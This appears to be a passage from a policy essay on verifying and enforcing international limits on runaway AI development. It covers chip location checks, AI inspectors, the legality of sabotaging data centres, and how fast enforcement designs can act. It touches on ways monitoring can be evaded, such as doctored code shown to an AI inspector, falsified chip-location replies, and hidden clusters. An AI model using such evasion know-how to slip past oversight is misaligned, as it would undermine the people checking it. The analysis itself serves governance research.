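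Inspectors would make a state that obeys the rules less likely to be attacked over a false alarm, so a smaller threat could deter states from cheating. Suppose a state's lawful AI industry is worth 15 to it, and a rival destroys the industry after any false alarm. Over ten reviews, forgoing forbidden projects is worth about 5 on average with spies alone, but nearly 14 with inspectors. If a forbidden project would be worth 100 and sabotage would stop it 80 per cent of the time, the extra harm needed to deter the state falls from about 18 to 8.

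They could also clear a guilty project by mistake. If they wrongly cleared a quarter of the recursions that the analysts had caught, the chance of an undetected recursion after a clean report would double, from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent. That is still low, but governments might spy less themselves once they had an official certificate.

Delaney thinks verification will largely determine whether a standoff based on sabotage threats can last for years. If neither side is confident that the other is complying, each has a reason to break out first.

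### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposed inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding military preparations. Inspectors of AI projects, though, would have to go inside the building, which could expose trade secrets and classified work.

One proposal is to use AI systems as inspectors. An AI would read a project's code and commands on site, compare them with what the owner had declared, and send out a short report, or only a verdict on whether the site was creating destabilizing models. A human inspector might remember the code and pass it on, but an AI inspector could stay on site, and the owner could delete it afterwards.

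Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an AI inspector will work only if it is competent, trustworthy and hard to fool. The project's owner might show it doctored code. The rival might have built it to smuggle out secrets, or to report a violation whenever the rival wanted one. Having each side supply its own inspector wouldn't solve the problem, because the two would presumably disagree in the cases that mattered.

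Engineers can't yet resolve such doubts by looking inside the model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A verdict alone would also be a weak basis for a military decision, because a president would want to know what the AI had found. The answer might be the secret that the arrangement was supposed to protect.

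### The tools available in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site visits by human inspectors as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

To verify a limit on computing power, inspectors must also account for every AI chip that could help to exceed it, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. That would be difficult today. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. A state could admit inspectors to all its declared data centres and still run a recursion on chips that nobody had counted.

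Location checks could make this harder. A server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect several such measurements to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

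The US Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says Nvidia's representatives told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet the requirements. In November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

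The Chip Security Act is weaker than what MAIM's proponents had in mind. Officials could choose on-site audits instead of electronic checks, and the audits need only be "periodic". The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested chips that disable themselves outside an approved area, and off-switches that states would control jointly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill must not be interpreted as requiring kill switches or geographical locks. Above all, the bill would help the American government find chips abroad but give China no information about American data centres.

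Other tools would give some information about what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for measuring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. If the measurements couldn't rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments would check that they stayed off.

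*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a data centre's traffic without revealing its contents. Equipment on the connection to the outside world records the time and turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. If inspectors later ask what the chips were doing at a particular time, the owner must show that the declared work matches the hashes.

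Monitoring power use could expose undeclared work, but someone would still have to judge whether the declared work was forbidden. Power use doesn't show whether AIs are serving customers or designing their successors, so inspectors would need to see at least some of what the AIs produced.

### Promising safety to certified sites

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will protect data centres that only run consumer services from sabotage. Governments could formalize this protection with certificates. An owner would declare what a site was for and accept monitoring, and rivals would promise not to sabotage it while the certificate was valid. If the owner blocked an inspection, the certificate might lapse after two weeks, which would leave time to settle a misunderstanding.

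India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January. The agreement shows that bitter rivals can tell each other where sensitive sites are in return for a promise not to attack them. But neither country was trying to stop the other's programme by force, and the agreement involves no inspectors.

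A certificate would have to prevent an attack despite any suspicion that remained after a clean inspection. Suppose a rival still sees a 1 per cent chance that the site is cheating, and rates the harm to itself at 10 from attacking and 1,000 from losing the AI race. Attacking is then just about worthwhile, even though the site has passed. If breaking a public promise not to attack would add 30 to the harm from attacking, the rival would need to see a 4 per cent chance of cheating before it attacked, so the site would be safe.

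Patell and Guest explain why such promises may not last. They discuss an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the same difficulties apply here. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has changed the balance of power. If the stakes in the example rose to 10,000, a suspicion of 0.4 per cent would justify an attack, despite the promise. New leaders may also have different aims from those who made the promise.

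Certificates could also create hiding places. A company might move forbidden research to a protected site the day after an inspection, so protection would have to depend on continuous monitoring. Since a data centre can switch to different work within hours, certificates would be safest for sites whose equipment is poorly suited to research.

### Whether threats would bring the inspectors in

Governments rarely invite foreign inspectors into important industries. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments need a strong reason to do so, and that fear of sabotage could provide one. A state that has done nothing wrong can make a mistaken attack less likely by opening its data centres to inspectors.

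MIRI's David Abecassis calls this argument circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could discover only through inspectors. He thinks the government could avoid the circularity only by threatening something else, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI. States would resist this as blackmail. If they gave in, the deterring government would have to examine their concessions very carefully before trusting them.

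Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone, such as spying, and develop into international verification as each round of inspections makes later threats more precise. Even inaccurate threats can make an innocent state want inspectors, because it has more reason to prove its innocence if a rival's spies often raise false alarms.

Abecassis's objection therefore shows that the process would be slow and dangerous at the start, rather than impossible. It would be most dangerous if governments treated refusal as proof of guilt. In the earlier example of 1,000 situations, 50 involve a recursion. If every guilty state refuses inspection and 90 per cent of innocent states accept, 95 innocent states refuse, and the chance that a refusing state is guilty is 50/145, or about 34 per cent. If only half of innocent states accept, the chance is less than 10 per cent.

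An innocent state may have good reasons to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

### What the agency would risk

If enforcement means sabotage, a verification agency's records could serve as a target list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that knowing where the computing clusters are could inform enforcement. Satellites already show where the biggest data centres are, but an inspector might also learn which cooling pump has no spare, how the generators get their fuel, and where the company keeps copies of its models.

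MAIM's proponents want AI projects to be vulnerable, so they might find some of this exposure useful. Suppose inside information raised a missile strike's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. If holding back were worth nothing to the target, the extra harm needed to deter it would fall from 100 to 25. But a strike with a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war would also become worthwhile at a suspicion of 14 per cent instead of 22, which would make mistaken attacks more tempting.

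The agency's staff would also attract suspicion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests staffing a verification authority with representatives of certain member states, who would have the most reason to report home. Inspectors would need to understand advanced AI research to recognise a recursion, so even an honest one could learn something valuable to a competitor at home. American intelligence used the weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, which would make assurances about an AI agency harder to believe.

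An attack could also end the inspections, as it did at Iran's bombed sites. Later alarms would then be no more reliable than they were before inspections began. A government considering sabotage should weigh this loss, which might be worth accepting to stop a recursion that was about to succeed, but hardly to delay one by a few weeks.

### When openness makes an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman build these risks into a general theory of arms control. In their model, one state can secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to discourage cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states can't reach an agreement.

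Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the condition for discouraging cheating is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *T* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. The cheat loses this reward if it is caught or its new weapons become known. *T* is what the cheat would gain from the weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

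Suppose *S* is 30, *T* is 100 and *k* is 5. If an attempt to build a weapon has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding within the period, monitors must detect at least 38 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. For a faster weapon, with a 30 per cent chance of success, they must detect at least 76 per cent. If monitoring that could detect more than 60 per cent would also show the rival how to win a war, the states could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. An intelligence recursion that took only months would resemble the faster weapon.

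Without this conflict between openness and security, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because states could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors never raise false alarms, but note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms matter for AI because a state that expects to be punished even if it complies has less to gain from complying.

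Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and the British government feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The arms races Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

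The theory explains these cases well, but governments sometimes exaggerate the danger of openness. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Domestic politics can also help produce agreements. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to accept limits they had refused.

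### Why AI may be harder to inspect than uranium

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states can limit. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many other secrets.

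Nuclear technology is hard to identify as civilian or military, but it occupies a small and separate part of the economy. An inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or financial system. Cyber weapons and drones look like civilian technology and also have many uses, so Vaynman and Volpe place them in a "dead zone", where states have made almost no arms-control agreements.

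In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they put AI in the dead zone too, and call proposals for an AI version of the IAEA "fundamentally flawed" when applied to large general-purpose models. Inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose military systems and commercial secrets.

This is a strong objection to an agency that tried to supervise all AI, but an agency could have a much narrower task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that inspectors can account for computing power less intrusively than for the other resources that go into AI. To enforce a cap on the number of chips in a building, they would hardly need to see any code. The red line that MAIM's proponents prefer is harder to verify, because recognising a recursion requires knowing what the chips are working on. The earlier, physical lines that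 Abecassis favours would therefore expose fewer secrets, although states would have to give up more to respect them.

The largest data centres may still contain military secrets. Patell and Guest note that the American military has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government could move military work to separate buildings and exempt them from inspection, but rivals would wonder what else those buildings contained.

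Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by giving it distinctive hardware or digital watermarks. This could help inspectors avoid military secrets, but it would do little to stop an intelligence recursion, which a company could run for commercial reasons on ordinary civilian chips.

### How far safeguards would help

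The best precedent for limited reporting is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector that did not reveal how the permitted missile worked. This helped make inspections acceptable to both sides after years of disagreement.

Nobody has a comparable detector for AI research. The closest substitute is an agency that sees everything but reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could solve the problem in principle, if both sides trust the agency to report violations and to keep intelligence services out. Governments would be most likely to doubt the agency after an alarm, when they would want to see the evidence themselves.

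The agency could also delay the release of site data. It might report a violation immediately but keep the supporting details secret for six months. Hashing makes this practical, because the owner can keep the original records on site while the agency holds only the hashes needed to check them later. Delay works well for information that soon becomes outdated, such as what a company was training last spring, but does little to protect the layout of a cooling system, which may stay the same for years.

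The safest policy is not to record such details. Inspectors who are counting chips don't need a plan of the pumps, and the agency could forbid them to make one. It could also refuse to hire anyone who was recently an intelligence officer and let the host state check the inspectors' instruments.

These safeguards wouldn't stop a state from expelling inspectors after an attack. The states making the threats would have to promise some restraint, such as waiting 30 days after an adverse finding before doing anything more than spying. The accused state could use that time to explain itself or stop the work, but it could also finish a recursion, so a fixed delay would be acceptable only if the breakout time were much longer than a month.

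Location data would remain the most awkward problem. Large data centres are already visible, so listing them adds little to the risk of sabotage. Copies of a company's models are much harder to find, and a government that feared sabotage would want to keep their locations secret. But unless inspectors knew where the copies were, they could not be sure that a project had stopped.

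## Who could lawfully decide on sabotage and carry it out

A government may be certain that a rival has crossed a red line and still have no legal right to act. The law matters even to governments willing to break it, because it affects whether allies will help them, whether other states will punish them, and whether the victim may lawfully hit back.

### Force and threats of force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The drafters transferred the right to resort to force from individual states to the Security Council (The National, 2026). The ban has three exceptions: a state may consent to the use of force on its territory, the Council may authorize force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

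In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. States may still deter others by promising to defend themselves, as long as the defence would be necessary and proportionate. Under the same rule, a government may threaten to bomb a data centre only in circumstances where the bombing would be lawful.

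MAIM's proponents hope that fear of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors, but an unlawful threat of force could undermine the resulting inspection treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by such a threat is void. If the threats included missile strikes, a rival's later government could argue that the treaty had never bound it. Threats of milder sabotage would not cause this problem.

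### Self-defence against an AI project

AI research is not an armed attack, so a saboteur claiming self-defence would have to argue that it could lawfully act before an attack. Lawyers have debated this since 1837, when British forces from Canada crossed the border and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation".

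Middle East Eye reports three views of self-defence that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes:

- **Strict:** a state may use force only after an attack.
- **Anticipatory:** a state may also act against an imminent attack. "Imminent" can mean that the attack is about to happen, or that an enemy has the intent and ability to attack and this is the last chance to stop it.
- **Preventive:** a state may act against a danger that could develop later. Milanovic considers this unlawful.

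Some lawyers, such as Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame University, hold that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful unless the UN Security Council authorizes them (International Bar Association, *Airstrikes on Iran*). Neither the Council nor the International Court of Justice has ever clearly endorsed anticipatory or pre-emptive self-defence, according to ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal*.

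MAIM's best legal argument is the "last chance" version of the anticipatory view. But this version requires an intent to attack, and a company automating its research does not show that its government intends to attack anyone. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. They concluded that this development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They were writing about AI research in general, however, and a project about to produce a weapon that could disarm a nuclear power would give its rivals a better case.

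The danger of losing control of an AI may be the best moral argument for sabotage, but it fits the law of self-defence even less well, because a state that is merely reckless isn't planning an attack. A saboteur could plead necessity, a narrow excuse for breaking a legal obligation in the face of grave and imminent peril, but most lawyers don't think it can cover the use of force.

Governments have recently stretched the right of self-defence a long way. When Israel justified its attack on Iran to the Security Council in June 2025, it accused Iran of enriching uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructing inspectors and drawing up warhead plans, according to Völkerrechtsblog. A state that sabotaged an AI project would presumably make similar accusations, though not about warhead plans. The United States also claimed self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that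 critics found its letter to the UN weak on whether any attack was imminent. Iran called the claim "a gross distortion of international law" in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated.

The American government made the same claim after attacking Iran again in 2026, calling its actions "necessary and proportionate" (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* rejects this justification. The law could eventually change if enough states accepted such claims, but so far they have met loud objections.

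A missile strike on a data centre is an armed attack, so if the strike is unlawful, the target could lawfully respond with force, and its allies could lawfully help.

### Sabotage that stops short of force

Whether a cyber operation counts as force depends mainly on its effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) says that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial guide to the law written by international experts, also considers how directly the operation caused those effects. A hack that made a power plant explode would probably count as force. Corn and Jensen, in a summary of their work for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, say that poisoning an AI's training data probably would not. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but Corn and Jensen knew of no state that had said so.

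Milder sabotage may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the result the saboteur intends. A state that corrupts the data in order to dictate China's policy may be coercing China. This is awkward for MAIM, which works only if the target understands that it must change its policy to avoid sabotage. A secret saboteur may therefore break fewer rules than one that announces its red lines, even though announcing them makes a misunderstanding less likely.

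A state can sometimes justify sabotage as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that it may commit in response to another state's violation of international law, to make that state comply. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures may not include force or threats of force. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, so pausing a training run is easier to defend than deleting the model.

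Countermeasures also require an earlier violation, and Corn and Jensen find that AI research usually isn't one. If the United States and China had a treaty against running an intelligence recursion, a breach by either would be a violation, and the other could lawfully respond with non-forcible sabotage, but not with missiles.

The law on spying is also unsettled. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three groups. France and the 55 members of the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computer systems in another state violates its sovereignty. Most Western states see a violation only if the access also causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

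Stealing a model leaves the victim's computers working normally, so it is clearly unlawful only on the French and African view. Poisoned training data may do no visible harm for months or years, which makes a violation hard to prove on the usual Western view. Kurosaki expects the law to move towards the stricter view, partly because the United States now treats its own models as assets to protect. The legal ambiguity gives American spies room to work, but it also leaves American AI companies without clear legal protection from foreign spies. MAIM benefits from this ambiguity because both sides need to spy. If the stricter view prevailed, even the mildest steps on the escalation ladder would be unlawful.

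| Rung | Likely legal position today |
|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban, but many states say that unauthorized access violates sovereignty |
| Covert sabotage | Probably not force; may violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention |
| Overt cyberattack | Force if it causes serious physical damage; otherwise disputed |
| Strikes on data centres or power plants | Force; unlawful without consent, Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence |
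| Wider hostilities | Force; probably disproportionate even in self-defence |

Governments could also agree on limits to retaliation. In *Big Data and War*, the University of Virginia law professor Paul Stephan proposes that states should not use armed force in response to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury to people or property. Such a rule would make covert tampering less likely to start a war, but also more tempting.

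### The veto protects the saboteur too

A permanent member of the Security Council could veto measures against its own sabotage as easily as measures against its own AI project. It could also prolong its claim to be acting in self-defence, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace, and the member could veto those measures.

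The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak in Resolution 487 only because the United States chose not to veto the resolution. Permanent members are less willing to let the Council condemn their own attacks. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, including by mining its harbours. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling.

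Vetoing a Security Council resolution against an attack doesn't make the attack lawful. Other governments could still impose sanctions on the attacker, and the General Assembly could condemn it. A small state with no ally among the permanent members would face a greater risk, because the Security Council could order every UN member to act against it. The law therefore restrains such a state more than it restrains the two superpowers.

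### Each state judges and acts alone

In MAIM's simplest form, each state decides for itself whether to sabotage a project, and nobody can block that decision by voting. No treaty is necessary, so a project in Britain or the Emirates is as exposed to sabotage as one in the United States.

Nothing determines when the sabotage must stop. An attacker could continue after the recursion had ended, or demand further concessions. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that the standoff as a whole might end after wealth from AI eases tensions between the powers. The powers would then supervise a slow recursion together, accepting little risk and negotiating how to share the benefits. But this is a hope for a calmer period, and it includes no rule for when a government must end its sabotage.

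### An agency finding as the trigger

States could instead promise to sabotage a project only after a verification agency had found a violation. They would carry out the sabotage with their own hackers or armed forces. The agency would have to rely on its members' intelligence about any non-member country where it had no inspectors.

The voting rule would determine who could block a finding. If the United States and China could each veto one, the agency would be no more useful against them than the Security Council. A way around this could be modeled on the snapback procedure, under which a veto couldn't stop sanctions on Iran from returning. The chief inspector's finding could take effect after 15 days unless three-quarters of the agency's board rejected it.

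Such a finding would be good evidence that a state had broken the treaty, which would help justify countermeasures such as a cyberattack that paused a training run. It would not make a missile strike lawful, because the agency can't give states a right to use force that the Charter denies them.

The inspectors might become reluctant to report violations. In 2003 the IAEA's Director General avoided the word "non-compliance" about Iran, even though using it would only have sent the case to the Security Council. An official whose report could start an attack would have a stronger reason to soften it.

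Sabotage would end when the agency certified that the project had stopped. The agency would have to get back into the site to certify this, and the experience with Iran suggests that a state under attack may refuse to let it in.

### A treaty that authorizes its parties to act

In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed international agreements to stop all large training runs, including those of governments and armed forces. The signatories would track every AI chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the signatories should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. Yudkowsky argued that they should fear war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium, and that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He didn't specify who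 would weigh the intelligence or order the airstrike.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft MIRI researchers published in November 2025, supplies much of the missing procedure. Its governing Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware.

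Under the draft, attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the parties should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker may not take territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish a statement explaining what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the threat is gone, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

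A party doesn't need the Executive Council's approval to attack, so nobody can veto an attack beforehand. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus. If the United States wrongly attacked a Chinese data centre, it could therefore block a ruling against itself. Surprise inspections also require consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of one of its own sites. Its rival could treat that refusal as evidence and attack anyway.

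The draft also sets a low standard of proof. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove that a forbidden model was dangerous. The government would still have to show that attacking the data centre was proportionate. That would be difficult if the model was no better than DeepSeek-R1, which anybody could download in 2025. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many.

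A treaty could legalize some sabotage that is now unlawful. The parties to MIRI's draft treaty would consent in advance to attacks on their own forbidden projects, though lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid after a government withdraws it. The parties would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, which would explicitly protect some spying.

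States that never joined the treaty would not have consented to it, so it can't impose duties on them. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft nevertheless claims the same right to attack these states, based on self-defence under Article 51. This relies on the same disputed view that self-defence permits preventive attacks, though more states would have endorsed it. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters, and it would remain open to attack.

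An older treaty shows how a state can exceed a limited right to intervene. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus. Each reserved the right to act alone if they couldn't agree on a joint response to a violation, but only to restore the arrangements they had guaranteed. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek government, and its troops are still there. MIRI's draft forbids permanent occupation, but it too lets the attacker decide whether the danger has passed.

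### Jointly held off-switches

Sabotage would be less violent if the target had already installed the means to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a multilateral form of maiming but do not explain how they would work. The notes to MIRI's draft suggest three arrangements:

- The United States and China install switches in their large clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's.
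- New chips need regular approval from several states and stop working without it.
- Countries move important AI equipment to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

Requiring chips to receive regular approval to keep running is probably the hardest control to evade, because an owner who cuts off communication also cuts off the approvals. If the chip had only a simple off-switch, the owner might block the signal to shut down. A chip that needs approval would still have to be designed so that the owner's engineers couldn't remove the lock.

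Such switches would be only one part of the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher recommend. They would not affect chips without switches, including those of countries outside the agreement. Their main legal advantage is consent, because turning off a chip under rules its owner accepted is much easier to defend than breaking into a data centre. If the shutdown is temporary, it ends when the states turn the chip back on.

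No voting rule works well when only two countries hold switches. If either can act alone, one mistaken government can stop all of its rival's AI, but if both must agree, a country can protect its own project by refusing.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would spread the power among more states. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few monitored sites and supervise frontier research there. It could punish a state by restricting its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Separately, a minority of members, for example 30 per cent, could shut down a project even if the organization objected.

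Suppose there are ten members. When a project is innocent, each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop it. When it is dangerous, each has a 60 per cent chance of voting to stop it. If their judgements are independent, the results are as follows:

| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of stopping an innocent project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
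| 3 | 7% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Requiring three votes works much better than either letting any state act alone or requiring every state to agree. But real governments share intelligence and vote with their allies. If the United States could always count on two allies' votes, it could in effect order sabotage by itself.

The strategy also keeps unilateral attack as a last resort. If a state kept chips outside the system, or someone captured the organization, any capable state could still strike the data centres, which would be far from cities. This guards against an organization that abuses its power, but it also means that a government that loses the vote can attack anyway.

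Getting the superpowers to join would be difficult. Under the strategy, willing countries, perhaps including France and Britain, would form a coalition and announce in advance when they might intervene against dangerous projects. A threat of military intervention would face the same legal objections as MAIM, including the risk that a treaty obtained by such a threat would be void.

| Design | Who judges | Who can block action | States outside the treaty | How the action ends |
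|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state alone | Any capable state | Nobody | No treaty, so every state is exposed | When the attacker chooses |
| Agency finding | Inspectors and the agency's board | The board, under its voting rule | Findings depend on members' intelligence | The agency certifies that the project has stopped |
| Treaty authorization | Any party, with a later review | Nobody beforehand | Parties claim a right to attack them too | Certification, loss of the chips, or the attacker's own decision |
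| Joint off-switches | The states that hold the switches | Holders who refuse to act, if too few remain | Switches don't reach their chips | The holders restore the chips, unless the shutdown is permanent |

### Whether each design is fast enough

A design can prevent a breakout only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

The process that led to Iran's latest referral to the Security Council would fail this test. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and voted to refer it on 9 September 2026. The two decisions were about 450 days apart, not counting any time the Council would need to act.

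For the four designs, the next table assumes that a decision takes 7 days for a government acting alone, 45 for an agency, 14 under the treaty and 14 for the off-switch holders. It also assumes that sabotage takes 21 days to prepare and carry out, while an off-switch takes one. MIRI's draft gives some basis for the treaty's figure. An accused state has five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of an order. Another eight days for the inspection and the decision would make 14.

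| Design | Days to decide | Days to act | Days left for detection if breakout takes 180 days | Days left for detection if breakout takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state alone | 7 | 21 | 152 | 32 |
| Agency finding | 45 | 21 | 114 | None |
| Treaty authorization | 14 | 21 | 145 | 25 |
| Joint off-switches | 14 | 1 | 165 | 45 |

With a breakout time of 180 days, every design leaves more than three months to notice the project. Speed then matters less than sound judgement, so states can use a slower agency.

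With 60 days, the differences matter. Suppose spies would need 40 days to detect a recursion and resident inspectors 20. A state acting alone on its spies' reports would be too late. The treaty would work only with inspectors, while the off-switches would work with either inspectors or spies. The agency would fail even if it detected the project at once. With inspectors, it could succeed if it cut its decision time to 15 days, but a 30-day wait before sabotage, which might otherwise be a sensible safeguard, would make it too slow again.

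Stopping a project once may not be enough. If inspectors detect a 60-day project after 20 days, and the treaty's members take 14 days to decide and 21 to prepare a missile strike, the missiles arrive on day 55. A developer that has saved its work and can move it to another data centre then needs only five more days to finish. An off-switch would have stopped the project on day 35, with 25 days of work left. If the breakout time were 180 days instead of 60, the missile strike would leave 125 days of work.

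States can also lengthen the breakout time. MIRI's draft would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at half their maximum speed, sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But 1,600 hidden chips, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, could reach it in 15 days. Reaching the limit is far from building superintelligence, but the example shows how much the time available depends on finding the chips.

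A short breakout time also makes it harder to act lawfully. Under the "last chance" view of self-defence, a government should wait while other ways of stopping the danger remain. If breakout takes 60 days and a strike takes 21, the last chance to order the strike comes on day 39. Ordering it on day 10 may be unlawful, but after day 39 it would be too late. To follow the rule, the government would have to know when the recursion began and how long it will take.
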